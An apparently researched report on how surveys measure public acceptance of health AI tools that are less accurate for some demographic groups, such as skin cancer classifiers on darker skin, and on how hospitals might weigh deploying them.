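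If most people struggle with the definitions of fairness, asking them to pick one won't reveal much about what they value. Describing the consequences would probably work better, such as ten more missed cancers in one group or 100 more false alarms in another. Even simple fairness ratings can mislead. Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026), in *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, found that irrelevant details made a racially discriminatory model seem more racially fair.

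### Calling a gap unfair and rejecting the tool

Even if a survey finds that most people call a tool's accuracy gap unfair, most people may still want the tool. People judge whether the gap is unfair by comparing how the tool works for two groups, but to decide whether to use it, they have to compare it with whatever would replace it. Suppose a skin cancer tool finds 90% of cancers on light skin and 70% on dark skin, and the available doctors find 60% on both. Someone could call the tool unfair and still want everyone to have it.

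Fairness ratings can be a poor guide to which system people would want. In a study by Tong and colleagues, when separate models for Race A and Race B were 88% and 78% accurate, participants tended to rate a final system with the same gap as fairer than one that was 88% accurate for both races. But the equal system is just as good for Race A and correctly diagnoses ten more of every 100 patients in Race B, so it is hard to believe that participants wanted a hospital to choose the unequal one. They may have taken "fair" to mean consistent with the evidence about each group, or have doubted that the equal system was possible.

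Philosophers use the term "levelling down" for making things equal by making some people worse off and nobody better off. A hospital would level down if it replaced the tool in the skin cancer example with the doctors who find 60% of cancers on both kinds of skin. The gap would disappear, but doctors would miss more cancers in both groups. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) argues that only a strict egalitarian, who values equality above all else, could support levelling down for its own sake. Anyone else would need to show that greater equality brings another benefit that outweighs the harm. The article quotes the legal scholar Denise Réaume, who observes that people excluded from voting ask for the vote, not for the abolition of elections.

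This argument only applies to a tool that is better than the alternative for everyone. If the doctors found 80% of cancers on both kinds of skin, dark-skinned patients would be worse off with the tool, and a person could reject it because of the gap without being a strict egalitarian. She might also reject it if developers could soon fix the gap, or if she thought that using the tool would remove the pressure on them to fix it. Unfairness can be a good reason to refuse a tool, but usually only when combined with a belief about the alternatives.

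There is some evidence that people will accept bias when the alternative is a less accurate system. *People can change, and patterns can be broken* (Bosri, Lorimer and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 777 US adults about automated decisions. In one scenario, a system estimated people's risk of heart disease to set their health insurance premiums. Participants chose from four versions of the system, ranging from one that strongly favored a group but was otherwise correct to one that favored nobody but was highly incorrect. Most participants (78%) chose one of the two more accurate versions, and 45% chose the most biased version.

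However, the question was about insurance prices, not diagnosis, and "bias" meant favoring a group rather than being less accurate for it. The favored group was brown-haired people, which probably made the bias seem less serious than racial bias would. Participants also couldn't reject all four versions. In their written answers, they often treated unfair results as a kind of inaccuracy, so they may not have thought they were choosing between fairness and accuracy. Wang (2023) reports a similar conclusion from three studies with 2,411 participants, in which possibly biased people consulted possibly biased AI when making decisions. Participants did not always object to the use of biased AI.

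None of these researchers asked the same people both whether a measured accuracy gap in a health tool was unfair and whether they would use the tool anyway. Even with only the total for each question, we could estimate how many people object to the gap but wouldn't refuse the tool. If 70 of 100 people called a gap unfair and 30 would refuse the tool, then between 40 and 70 people think the gap is unfair but are willing to use the tool or undecided.

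## Do people in the group served less well answer differently?

People might be warier of a tool that is less accurate for their own group, because they would suffer the extra errors and because doctors and hospitals may have treated them badly before. Or they might be more willing to try it, because a flawed tool could still be better than the care they get now. Either response can be sensible, depending on whether the tool or the available doctor is more accurate for people like them.

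No health study seems to have described an accuracy gap to participants and compared the answers of the people it affects with everyone else's. Researchers have instead compared how different groups feel about AI, in general or in health care, and the results are mixed.

### Signs of greater wariness

Some Black Americans think of the accuracy gap without prompting. For *Who Is Included in Human Perceptions of AI?*, Lee and Rich (2021) interviewed 15 Black and six white people about AI that screens for skin cancer. They mainly chose people who mistrusted medicine. Thirteen participants wanted to know how accurate the AI was. Six, all of them Black, worried that it might be biased before they had seen any description of it, and they also asked about its accuracy on darker skin. One white man said he hadn't thought about race until he read a description that promised no discrimination. But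 three Black participants believed that AI could not be biased.

In a 2020 survey of 2,700 US adults, 40% of Black respondents and 30% of White respondents were concerned or very concerned that AI would worsen discrimination against people based on their health risks. *Surveying Public Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (Beets, Newman and colleagues, 2023) reports these figures from its own analysis of the data. The question was about people at high risk of illness, not about AI that misses more illness in one racial group. The review also found that White Americans were the more concerned group when asked about AI that monitors mental health. Pew's 2026 survey found little difference between Black and White adults in their comfort with a doctor using AI.

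The clearest evidence of wariness comes from a survey of 130 patients, 45 of them Black, at a dermatology clinic in Alabama between December 2024 and April 2025. According to *Patient perceptions of artificial intelligence integration in dermatology*, Black patients were less accepting than White patients of visits in which AI helps the dermatologist. The difference was about half a point on a measure based on ratings from 1 to 4. It remained after the researchers adjusted for age, income, education and experience with technology. Of these factors, only experience with technology predicted acceptance. The researchers found no consistent differences between groups for apps that work without a dermatologist.

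The researchers also report that darker skin predicted lower acceptance, separately from race. However, the published estimate (−0.245) lies outside its own confidence interval (0.059 to 0.431), so one of them must have the wrong sign. If the estimate's sign is wrong, patients with darker skin were more accepting than lighter-skinned patients of the same race.

Most of these patients were returning to a clinic where they already had a dermatologist. They had less to gain from AI than someone who can't get an appointment, so we should expect them to be wary of it.

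### Signs of greater willingness

People who have had bad experiences with doctors may compare AI with those doctors. For *Promise or Peril?*, Parker, Vardoulakis and Harrington (2026) surveyed 18 Black adults from one city in the southeastern United States in June and July 2024, 16 of whom then joined workshops. The researchers explained how bias can get into AI and showed videos of a mental health chatbot and a program that detects pain from people's faces.

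Fifteen of the 18 wanted AI used in their own skin cancer screening, and 14 expected AI to reduce racial bias in health care. In the workshops, one man said he would have better chances with AI than with a white doctor. He also expected AI to diagnose skin cancer better than a doctor could, even after the group had discussed how insufficient data can make a tool biased. Another participant liked the idea of "at least having something to check the doc". Parker and colleagues describe this as a hope that AI will be armor against biased care.

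Others thought that AI would inherit the biases of the people who made it. "We don't need the machine to feel the same way about us," one woman said. Another pointed out that even if a program correctly detects a Black patient's pain, medical staff still decide whether to treat it. She would feel a little better if the AI also checked afterward that the patient had received the care they needed. Several participants wanted to see research or evidence of benefit first, one wanted mental health tools to be used alongside therapy, and some warned against relying on AI completely. Some also refused outright. The man who trusted AI over a white doctor did not want it used if he had surgery.

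The workshops did not include a measured accuracy gap, so we don't know how participants would have reacted to a tool that found, say, 90% of cancers in White patients and 70% in Black patients. Some already regarded bias in AI as inevitable, and such people may react less to news of a gap. *Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms* (2025), which covers hiring and bail, provides weak evidence of this. Its participants, on average, considered decisions in both areas unfair. Telling some of them that hiring was unjust to marginalized groups slightly lowered only one of their four ratings of hiring's fairness.

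We also can't use the 18 answers to estimate what share of Black Americans hold any of these views. Eleven of the 18 (61%) expected AI to lead to better health outcomes, compared with 38% of adults in Pew's 2022 survey. Even if the 18 had been a random sample, the true share among Black adults could plausibly be anywhere from 39% to 80%. But Parker and colleagues recruited them from people who had volunteered for Google's research, and required an interest in racial equity in health. Four worked in health care. The researchers make no statistical comparisons with the national figures, and used the survey mainly to guide the discussions. Workshops like these are better for learning which reasons and conditions people have in mind, and a larger survey could then offer those as answer choices.

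A much larger study also found more trust among Black Americans, though it asked about AI in general rather than health AI. Between May 2023 and August 2024, Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues asked about 12,000 US adults to describe AI with a metaphor and to say how much they trusted it and how willing they were to use it (*From tools to thieves*, 2025). Non-white participants, and Black participants in particular, trusted AI more than white participants did and were more willing to adopt it. The researchers call this surprising because AI systems often work less well for non-white users.

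The metaphors participants used for AI may explain the extra trust. Non-white participants more often compared AI to a genie or a god, while white participants more often compared it to a search engine. Cheng and colleagues worry that people who see AI as magical may rely on it too much. If some of the extra trust comes from not knowing about AI's failures, news of an accuracy gap could reduce it sharply. But the study can't show this, and people who trust AI in general may not choose it for a diagnosis. In the experiment by Robertson and colleagues, Black respondents trusted AI companies more than White respondents did, but they didn't choose the AI clinic more often.

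Hope and worry can also be strong in the same group. *Differing perspectives on artificial intelligence in mental healthcare among patients* reports a survey of 500 people in the United States. About 61% of Black participants and 47% of white participants expected AI to improve mental health care over the next five years. But Black participants were also more likely to be very concerned that AI would misdiagnose people. Asking only about benefits or only about errors would have shown just one of these differences.

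### Does mistrust of doctors make AI more attractive?

Lee and Rich also ran an experiment that tests part of the argument for greater willingness. They measured medical mistrust among Black and white adults with 12 questions, such as whether doctors have the best interests of the respondent's ethnic group in mind. A week later, participants imagined sending photographs of their skin for cancer screening to either an AI or a doctor, with the descriptions otherwise the same. They rated trust and fairness from 1 to 7. The researchers analyzed 187 people, 45% of them Black, and split them in half by level of mistrust. Nearly three-quarters of the high-mistrust half were Black.

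| Group | Trust in the AI | Trust in the doctor | Fairness of the AI | Fairness of the doctor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low medical mistrust | 4.98 | 5.78 | 5.18 | 5.99 |
| High medical mistrust | 4.66 | 5.01 | 4.81 | 5.17 |

People with low mistrust clearly preferred the doctor. Among people with high mistrust, the difference between the doctor and the AI was not statistically significant. They trusted the AI slightly less than the low-mistrust group did, and the gap between the groups was larger for the doctor. Mistrust of doctors may therefore weaken the preference for a doctor without making AI more appealing.

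Even that conclusion is uncertain. People trusted the doctor more than the AI by 0.80 points in the low-mistrust group and by 0.35 points in the high-mistrust group. Judging by the published standard errors, chance could easily produce that difference. The experiment also gave no accuracy figures, so it can't show whether people who mistrust doctors would still rate the doctor and the AI about equally after learning that the AI was less accurate for their group.

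### Is the reaction stronger when one's own group loses?

To test this directly, researchers would have to vary at random which group a tool serves less well. The closest experiment is about work, not health, and doesn't quite do this. In *Factors Influencing Perceived Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Wang, Harper and Zhu, 2020), 579 US workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk read about an algorithm that decided who earned a qualification for better-paid tasks. About half saw a table showing error rates of around 6% for every group. The others saw very unequal rates, such as 2.6% for men and 10.7% for women. Each worker was then told that the algorithm had passed or failed them, but this result was actually random.

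Failing lowered people's ratings of the algorithm's fairness by about 1.0 points on a 7-point scale, more than twice the 0.4-point drop from seeing unequal error rates across groups. Women, older people and non-white people did not give lower ratings overall. But those ratings include people who saw equal error rates, so they don't show whether women reacted more strongly than men to error rates that disadvantaged women.

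Self-interest may lead patients to give an accuracy gap more weight than the workers did. The workers immediately learned whether they had passed, but a patient usually can't tell whether her diagnosis is right. The tool's accuracy for people like her may be the best information she has about her risk of a wrong diagnosis.

A health experiment would also need to separate two reasons for objecting, a higher risk of error and being treated worse than others. Respondents could read one of four versions:

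| Version (invented figures) | Cancers found in the respondent's group | Cancers found in the other group |
|---|---|---|
| Equal and high | 90% | 90% |
| Other group served less well | 90% | 70% |
| Own group served less well | 70% | 90% |
| Equal and low | 70% | 70% |

If fewer people accept the tool when its accuracy drops from 90% to 70% only for the other group, they care about other people, because their own risk hasn't changed. If fewer accept it when it is 70% accurate for their own group and 90% for the other than when it is 70% accurate for both, they object to the inequality itself. A study that tested only the two unequal versions couldn't separate these reasons.

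### Sex, age, disability and language

The accuracy of tools can also vary by sex, age, disability or language, and researchers have much less evidence on these groups. The most detailed evidence comes from the Australian Values and Attitudes toward AI survey (AVA-AI) of March 2020. In *Measures of socioeconomic advantage are not independent predictors of support*, Frost, O’Shaughnessy and colleagues (2023) analyzed the answers of nearly 2,000 adults, weighted to resemble the population. Respondents considered three kinds of health AI, each with a drawback.

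| Drawback of the health AI | Support among all respondents | Support among men |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can explain its decisions | 28.7% | 32.5% |
| Patients must share personal data | 41.9% | 46.0% |
| Doctors lose skills | 27.0% | 31.6% |

Women were less supportive than men in all three cases. Cheng and colleagues also found that women trusted AI less, and in Pew's 2026 survey more women than men were uncomfortable with a doctor using AI. So to measure how women react to a tool that is less accurate for them, researchers would have to check whether women's acceptance fell more than men's, not just whether it ended up lower.

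The pattern by age is less consistent. In the Australian survey, 36% of people aged 18 to 34 supported AI that nobody can explain, compared with 25% of those 55 and over. But Cheng and colleagues found more trust among older Americans, and in Pew's 2026 survey the youngest adults were the least comfortable. The surveys asked different questions in different countries, but their differing results are a good reason not to use the Australian survey to predict how young people would respond now.

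People with a disability or chronic illness were no more or less supportive of health AI than other Australians. They were more likely to want an explanation of its decisions (81% rated this very or extremely important) and the option of talking to a person about their health (83%). Higher income and education predicted support for AI in general but not for the three kinds of health AI.

People who speak a language other than English at home were less likely than other respondents to say it was very important that the system treat everyone fairly. This is surprising, because AI that works mainly in English could easily serve them less well. They were also less likely to say that explanations were very important, and perhaps accuracy and accountability too. This might be because they use the top of a rating scale less often, not because they care less about fairness. Asking people to choose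 between tools would help to rule this out, because a general tendency to give lower ratings wouldn't affect which tool they picked. None of the questions stated an accuracy gap for any of these groups.

### How a national majority can hide the affected group

Suppose 100 of the 1,000 people in a poll belong to a group that a tool serves less well. If 30% of that group would use the tool, compared with 60% of everyone else, the 30-point gap lowers the overall result by only three points, from 60% to 57%. A journalist could truthfully report that most people would use the tool, even though most of the affected group would not.

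A real survey shows a milder form of this problem, in which the national result hides a difference between groups. *Public Opinion on Use of Race in Clinical Algorithms* reports that most Americans preferred that doctors use all available information, including race, when making health decisions, but Black and Hispanic respondents were more often opposed than White and Asian respondents.

Reporting each group's answers separately helps, but the estimates become much less precise. For a random sample of n people in which a share p gives some answer, the usual 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), which is widest when p is 50%.

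| Number of people | Margin of error for a result of 50% |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | ±3 points |
| 500 | ±4 points |
| 100 | ±10 points |
| 66 (Black participants in the mental health survey) | ±12 points |
| 25 (Asian participants in the mental health survey) | ±20 points |

If half of a subgroup of 100 in a poll of 1,000 say they would use a tool, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 40% to 60%. The true difference between the subgroup and the other 900 would have to be about 15 points for the poll to have an 80% chance of detecting it. These figures assume random sampling, and the real uncertainty is usually larger because many surveys use volunteers and weight their answers.

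Measuring how the affected group reacts to news of a gap takes even more people. If researchers told 50 of the 100 about the gap and not the other 50, the news would have to change acceptance by about 28 points for them to have the same chance of detecting the effect. Detecting a change of 10 points would take nearly 800 people from the group, and an ordinary national sample would need nearly 8,000 people to include that many.

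The practical solution is to recruit extra members of the affected group and give each of them less weight in the national total, as Robertson and colleagues did. Surveying only the affected groups is cheaper but doesn't allow a comparison with other people. Rinderknecht, Yang and colleagues (2025) surveyed 230 people this way in *Perspectives of Black, Latinx, Indigenous, and Asian Communities on Health Data Use*. About three-quarters of those who answered the question understood how AI can be used in health care, so some people in the affected groups may need an explanation of the tool before they can give an opinion on its accuracy.

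Researchers also have to recruit the people the tool serves less well. For a skin cancer classifier that is less accurate on dark skin, survey categories such as Black or non-white don't reliably identify those people. Many surveys count a light-skinned Hispanic man as non-white, though the lower accuracy may not affect him at all. A dark-skinned Indian woman may be greatly affected but appear in the results only as Asian.

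## How does survey wording change the answers, and do they predict use?

Two surveys of similar people about the same tool can get different answers because of their wording. Researchers have tested some wording choices with health AI. For others, the best evidence comes from risk communication, the study of how people understand medical risks. None of these experiments stated an accuracy gap between demographic groups, so they suggest which way wording might shift answers about such a gap, but not by how much.

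### Stating accuracy or errors

Whether accuracy was worded as "95% correct" or "5% wrong" made no significant difference to which AI system people chose in one study that included medical AI. Hunsicker, König and Langer (2025), in *Investigating choices regarding the accuracy-transparency trade-off of AI-based systems across contexts*, asked 468 people to choose a system for use in medicine, hiring, lending or criminal justice. The most accurate system was right 95% of the time but gave no insight into its decisions, while the most transparent was right only 75% of the time. Some participants read accuracy rates and others read error rates. Those who read accuracy rates trusted their chosen system slightly more, by 0.18 points on a 5-point scale.

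Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, measured what people did with an AI's advice. In their first experiment, 175 university students classified 60 images of tissue as healthy or diseased, with suggestions from a fictitious AI. The AI was wrong about all ten images of one type and right about the other 50, so its overall accuracy was 83%. An average can similarly hide a health tool's poor results for a small group.

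| What students read about the AI | Their error rate on the type it got wrong | Their later estimate of its error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 20% of its recommendations are wrong | 13% | 27% |
| 80% of its recommendations are correct | 20% | 35% |
| Nothing about its accuracy | 29% | 22% |

Vicente and Matute conclude that stressing errors protects people better than stressing accuracy. But the difference between the students who read about errors and those who read about accuracy could easily be due to chance. Only the students warned about errors did significantly better than those who read nothing, and only in the later part of the task.

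Whether people see an accuracy figure at all may matter more than how it is worded. Both papers cite work by Kim and Song, in which people accepted an AI's advice most readily when they knew nothing about its performance. If a survey gives half of respondents an accuracy figure for each group and gives the other half no figures, any drop in acceptance might be a reaction to learning that the tool makes mistakes, not to the gap between groups. Giving the second half the tool's overall accuracy would avoid this problem.

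### Giving the gap as a ratio or in percentage points

Suppose a tool finds 90% of cancers on light skin and 70% on dark skin. One could truthfully say that its detection rate is 20 percentage points lower on dark skin, or that it misses cancers there three times as often. The table compares these descriptions with those of a much smaller gap.

| Description of the result on dark skin (invented figures) | Finds 90% on light skin, 70% on dark | Finds 99% on light skin, 97% on dark |
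|---|---|---|
| Difference in the share of cancers found | 20 percentage points | 2 percentage points |
| Cancers found, relative to light skin | 22% fewer | 2% fewer |
| Cancers missed, relative to light skin | Three times as many | Three times as many |
| Extra cancers missed per 1,000 people checked, if 1% have cancer | 2 | 0.2 |

"Three times as many" describes both tools, although the gap is ten times as large for the first, so a respondent who reads only the ratio can't tell the two tools apart. Even the larger gap looks small in the last row because most people who use the tool don't have cancer.

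No health AI experiment seems to have compared these formats, but risk communication researchers have studied them for decades. *The benefits of providing absolute rather than relative risks* (Farmer, Freeman and colleagues, 2026) cites a 1993 study in which 57% of patients would choose a medicine when they read its benefit as a relative change, compared with 15% when they read it in absolute terms. In a later study it cites, 94% of doctors who saw the relative reduction in deaths agreed that a drug was effective, compared with 68% of those who saw the absolute reduction of two percentage points. Patients' answers were similar.

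Relative figures can also make harms, such as an accuracy gap, look larger. In *Treatment decision-making and the form of risk communication*, respondents said whether they would recommend a medication. Positive recommendations fell by more than two-thirds when respondents read only that it doubled the risk of breast cancer. They fell less when respondents saw the absolute risks and these were very low. Telling people that an AI tool "misses three times as many cancers" in one group would therefore probably put more of them off than saying it "finds 70% instead of 90%".

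Respondents may not notice that a format has left them poorly informed. Farmer and colleagues ran an experiment on the BBC News website in March 2019, using a story about mushrooms and mild cognitive impairment. Some people read that eating mushrooms lowered the risk by 50%, and others read that it lowered the risk from 19 to 9 in 100. Among the 1,093 people who completed the survey afterwards, those who had seen only the 50% figure made much larger errors when estimating the actual risks, and 97% of their estimates were wrong. Yet the two groups gave their versions similar ratings for ease of understanding.

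The safest format probably shows both groups' figures side by side. *The Effect of Alternative Summary Statistics for Communicating Risk Reduction* cites a review which found that people judged a treatment's effect more accurately when they saw outcomes both with and without it.

### Naming the group

The survey in five African countries described the tool as less accurate for "certain groups of people", without naming them. No experiment seems to have tested whether naming the group would change the answers, either for health AI or for other risks that differ between groups.

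Naming the group for which a tool is less accurate should change people's answers. Suppose a tool finds 90% of cancers in one group and 70% in another. If the survey doesn't name the groups, a respondent who thinks she is equally likely to be in either should expect the tool to find about 80% of cancers in people like her. If the survey says the tool is less accurate for darker skin, a light-skinned respondent learns that the figure for her is 90%, and a dark-skinned respondent learns that it is 70%. Light-skinned people should then be more willing to use the tool, and dark-skinned people less willing. Where most people have light skin, overall support could rise even as support among dark-skinned people falls.

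That prediction assumes people think mainly of themselves and take "some groups" as a warning, which many respondents in the African survey may not have done. Light-skinned people might also object more strongly on behalf of a group they can picture. The group's name may matter too, since "Black patients" is more likely than "people with darker skin" to remind respondents of racism in medicine.

### Naming the alternative

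There is direct evidence from health AI research that describing the alternative to AI changes people's answers. King's College London asked respondents whether they would trust an AI system or a doctor more to get the right outcome in four tasks. For half of the sample, the question described the doctor as "at the end of a long and busy shift".

| Task | Trusted "a doctor" more | Trusted the tired doctor more | Trusted AI more than "a doctor" | Trusted AI more than the tired doctor |
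|---|---|---|---|---|
| Providing psychological therapy | 78% | 55% | 5% | 12% |
| Deciding who is treated first in an emergency department | 65% | 50% | 10% | 16% |
| Predicting who is most at risk of a stroke | 58% | 45% | 13% | 18% |
| Detecting skin cancer from photographs | 51% | 40% | 17% | 24% |

For predicting strokes, the share who trusted the doctor more fell by 13 percentage points, although the AI was the same. It fell by 11 to 23 points for the other tasks. A survey that leaves respondents to imagine the alternative could therefore get quite different results from one that describes it.

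Not everyone who lost confidence in the doctor switched to AI. For strokes, trust in AI rose by five points, and the share who trusted both equally rose by two. The share who chose none of these answers rose from about 3% to about 9%. A worse alternative to AI may therefore make people more uncertain as well as more accepting of AI.

The question was about trust in getting the right outcome, so the answers don't show how many people would choose AI for their own care. It also left out a long wait and no care at all, which are common alternatives to a health AI tool. In a separate question, only 16% of respondents said they would be comfortable with AI making decisions without a professional's review if this significantly reduced waiting times, but the question didn't specify how long the wait would be.

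### Offering a middle option

Adding a middle option to a survey can change which side leads, because it may draw more people from one side than the other. Suppose the only answers are yes and no, and 45 of 100 people say they would use a tool while 55 say they wouldn't. If the survey adds "only if a doctor checks", 10 of the 45 and 25 of the 55 might choose it, leaving 35 who would use the tool and 30 who wouldn't.

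No health AI experiment seems to have added or removed a middle option while keeping the rest of the question the same. The British and American surveys that offered different options also differed in other ways. The medication survey provides a little evidence about uncertain answers, since more respondents answered "don't know" when they saw a reduction in heart disease risk in absolute terms than in relative terms. A clearer description of an accuracy gap might therefore produce more hedged answers, perhaps because the trade-off becomes harder to ignore.

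The label on the middle option matters too, because "only if a doctor checks" names a condition a hospital could meet and "not sure" doesn't.

### Telling people about a tool's limits

Learning that a tool has weaknesses doesn't always make people trust it less. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) tested this with 418 UK adults in October 2025. XAI, or explainable AI, gives users some indication of how it reached a prediction. Each participant saw 15 images of skin lesions with an AI's melanoma score, a score for how reliable the prediction was and a map of the areas that influenced it. They rated their trust from 0 to 100 and estimated the prediction's accuracy for each case. The most accurate 10% of participants could earn a bonus.

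Beforehand, the researchers randomly assigned participants to one of five introductions. One had no example predictions. Three had two examples each, which were both confident in one introduction, both unconfident in another, and one of each in the third. The fifth also had one confident and one unconfident example, but disclosed that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph could greatly change the AI's prediction, even though the lesion was the same.

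Participants who learned of the limitation trusted the predictions more than those who saw no examples, with average ratings of 73 and 67. They also estimated accuracy to be about six points higher. Both differences remained after the researchers adjusted for participants' general trust in AI, their knowledge and other characteristics. A separate questionnaire measured trust in the system as a whole, and the difference on that measure disappeared after the adjustment.

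However, the group that was told about the limitation had also seen two examples, which might have raised trust on their own. A fairer comparison is with the group that saw the same mix of examples without the warning. That group's average trust was about 71, and the two-point difference between the groups was not statistically significant. The experiment is therefore better evidence that disclosing a limitation did little harm to trust than that it increased trust.

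People might react differently to an accuracy gap between groups. A patient can try to take a sharper photograph, but she can't change her skin color. The limitation in the study also applied to everyone, so participants had no reason to feel that the tool treated them worse than others. And they rated predictions about strangers' skin, without deciding whether to rely on the tool for their own.

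### Do people do what they say?

No study seems to have told patients about an accuracy gap in a medical AI tool, asked whether they would use it, and then recorded whether they did. Less direct evidence suggests that people often use AI despite doubts about it.

In *AI, Bias, and Inclusion*, Talukdar and Salmani (2026) surveyed 100 students at a university in Calgary, Canada. They found that 89% agreed that AI can be biased and only 19% trusted it to make ethical decisions, yet 62% used AI in their daily lives. They averaged the answers to three questions about awareness of bias (76.7%) and four about trust (19.5%), and call the 57-point difference an awareness–trust gap. But both averages measure opinions, so the gap doesn't show how opinions relate to behavior.

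Of the students, 89% believed that AI can be biased and 62% used it daily, so at least half must have done both. Since 69% actively distrusted AI to make ethical decisions, at least three in ten must have done so while using it daily. The study doesn't report whether the students most aware of bias used AI less than the others. Most used it for schoolwork, while the questions about trust covered hiring and job interviews, so there is little inconsistency between their distrust and their use. The sample was 71% male and came from one university.

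Many respondents to the King's survey were anxious about the accuracy of AI in the NHS, but 15% had used a chatbot for health advice instead of contacting a family doctor or another NHS service. Everyone who had used a chatbot for health or wellbeing was asked for their top three reasons. The most common was convenience (46%), and 25% said they had been waiting too long for NHS services. Only 14% said they had thought the advice would be good enough. Access may therefore influence use more than a survey question about accuracy would suggest.

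People may also follow a tool's advice without trusting it much. In the experiment *Determinants of Laypersons' Trust in Medical Decision Aids*, 494 participants received advice on how urgent a medical problem was. Their average trust in the tool was 4.5 on a scale from 1 to 7, slightly above the midpoint, but 78% changed their judgment to follow its advice. Describing the tool as AI did not significantly change either measure.

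### Which way do the errors push?

Hypothetical choices can overstate how many people would use a tool, because saying yes in a survey takes no effort. In *How well do discrete choice experiments predict health choices?*, Quaife, Terris-Prestholt and colleagues (2018) combined six studies that compared people's survey choices with their real health decisions. The surveys correctly predicted 88% of the people who accepted what was on offer, but only 34% of those who declined it. If 50 of 100 people actually accepted, surveys with these error rates would predict 77 acceptances, 33 of them wrongly.

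Those studies weren't about AI, and hypothetical questions can also overstate refusal, because saying no in a survey doesn't mean losing an appointment or waiting longer for a result. The direction of the error probably depends on how people would encounter the tool. Surveys are likely to overstate use of an app that people have to find and download, and refusal of a tool that a hospital uses unless a patient objects.

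Predictions might improve if researchers accounted for differences between respondents. According to ISPOR's *Can Discrete Choice Experiment Technique Predict Real-World Healthcare Decisions?* (2019), one study found that choice experiments could predict real decisions once the analysis accounted for respondents' sex, skill with numbers, decision-making style, and attitude to and experience with the treatment or service.

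Online panels probably overstate the public's willingness to use AI, because they leave out people who rarely go online. Weighting by age or region doesn't fully correct this, since an older person who joins a panel may be more comfortable with technology than others of the same age. Panels can also overstate how well the public understands statistics. Ventura and colleagues describe their sample as representative of the UK, but 66% of it had at least a bachelor's degree. The size of the effect on acceptance is uncertain, and in the 2020 Australian survey, more educated people were no more supportive of health AI with specific drawbacks.

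Misunderstanding percentages can shift survey answers in either direction. A person who reads that a tool misses "200% more" cancers on dark skin may imagine something far worse than a rise from 10% to 30%. Another may read "20 percentage points fewer" as "20% fewer" and picture a slightly too small fall, from 90% to 72%. Simple accuracy figures are easier to understand. In *EUCA* (2021), a study of how to explain AI to ordinary users, almost all participants understood an accuracy or error rate, but many struggled with a margin of error. Even so, the students who read that an AI was 80% correct later guessed, on average, that 35% of its recommendations had been wrong.

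Random misunderstandings make people seem less sensitive to the accuracy gap than they are. If a larger gap would lower acceptance by 15 points among people who understand the figures, but a third of respondents ignore them, the survey would find a drop of only ten points. A larger sample wouldn't solve this problem, because respondents who ignore the figures don't react to the gap.

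## What should those who deploy a tool do about a known gap?

A hospital that knows a tool is less accurate for one group of patients can withhold it, offer it to everyone, or offer it only to patients for whom it works better than the care they would otherwise get. The hospital can also tell patients about the gap and have a doctor check the results, or wait for the developer to improve the tool. The best choice depends largely on how accurate doctors are for each group, which hospitals often don't know.

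### How many cancers does each option find?

In the two-group example, group A has 90 cancers and group B has 10. The tool finds 90% of the cancers in A and 70% in B. Doctors find 80% in A. The table compares the options if doctors also find 80% in B and if they find only 60% there.

| Option (invented figures) | Found in A (of 90) | Found in B (of 10), doctors at 80% | Total | Found in B (of 10), doctors at 60% | Total |
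|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Withhold the tool | 72 | 8 | 80 | 6 | 78 |
| Offer it to everyone | 81 | 7 | 88 | 7 | 88 |
| Offer it to A only | 81 | 8 | 89 | 6 | 87 |

If doctors find 80% of cancers in both groups, the hospital finds the most by using the tool for group A and keeping the doctors for group B. If doctors find only 60% in group B, the hospital should offer the tool to everyone. Each group then gets whichever is more accurate for it, so neither is made worse off to benefit the other. In both cases, the hospital finds the fewest cancers if it withholds the tool.

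Matching each group to the better option is harder than it looks in the table. Suppose a tool finds 70% of cancers in group B and doctors find 80%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, researchers would need about 290 cancers checked by the tool and another 290 checked by doctors, or fewer if both checked the same patients. A hospital that sees ten cancers a year in group B would have to pool its results with other hospitals.

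The hospital also has to decide who belongs to which group. Skin tone varies continuously, and a patient's recorded race is a poor guide to it. The hospital could measure skin tone and use the tool only within the range where it has performed well, but it would still have to choose where that range ends.

The table also assumes that B's care stays the same when A starts using the tool. B's care might improve, because doctors who no longer have to check 9,000 people in A could see people in B sooner. But if the hospital used the savings to employ fewer doctors, people in B could wait longer. And if people in B had no doctor, offering the tool only to A would find 81 cancers, while offering it to everyone would find 88.

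### What a doctor's check can add

The public likes human oversight, and in the American experiment about a rash, a clinician's presence mattered more than approval or certification. But "a doctor checks the result" can describe two arrangements with very different effects.

Suppose doctors find 80% of cancers in both groups, and their mistakes are independent of the tool's. If the doctor examines everyone and the hospital follows up anyone whom the doctor or the tool flags, they find 98% of cancers in A and 94% in B, or about 98 of 100 overall. If the doctor sees only the people the tool has flagged, and the hospital follows up only those the doctor also flags, they find 72% in A and 56% in B, or about 70 of 100 overall. That is ten fewer than doctors would find without the tool, and B does worse than under any option in the table.

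In practice the two results would be closer together, because some cancers are hard for both doctors and software to spot. Having the doctor examine everyone also saves no time and causes more false alarms. Still, a hospital that wants oversight to protect group B should have a doctor check the people in B whom the tool has cleared, because the extra missed cancers are among them.

Doctors also need to know about the gap. A doctor who knows only the tool's average accuracy has no reason to question its results more often for one group. The students who classified tissue images were better at rejecting an AI's wrong advice after reading a warning about its errors.

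### Improving the tool first

Waiting for a better tool also has a downside. Suppose the developer could improve the tool within a year so that it finds 90% of cancers in B. If doctors find 80% in both groups without the tool, withholding it that year means finding 80 of every 100 cancers. Using it only for A means finding 89, with no change in B's care.

So withholding the tool from A helps B only if it makes the improvement more likely or faster. It might, because a developer who has already sold a tool has less reason to pay for improvements. Suppose the developer would never fix a tool that hospitals offered to everyone, but would fix one they refused to buy. Refusing would then mean finding eight fewer cancers in the first year and two more in each later year, so the better tool would take four years to make up the loss. B would gain immediately, with eight cancers found instead of seven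 in the first year and nine in each later year. A contract that required the developer to improve the tool by a certain date, or lose the sale, could create the same pressure without the delay.

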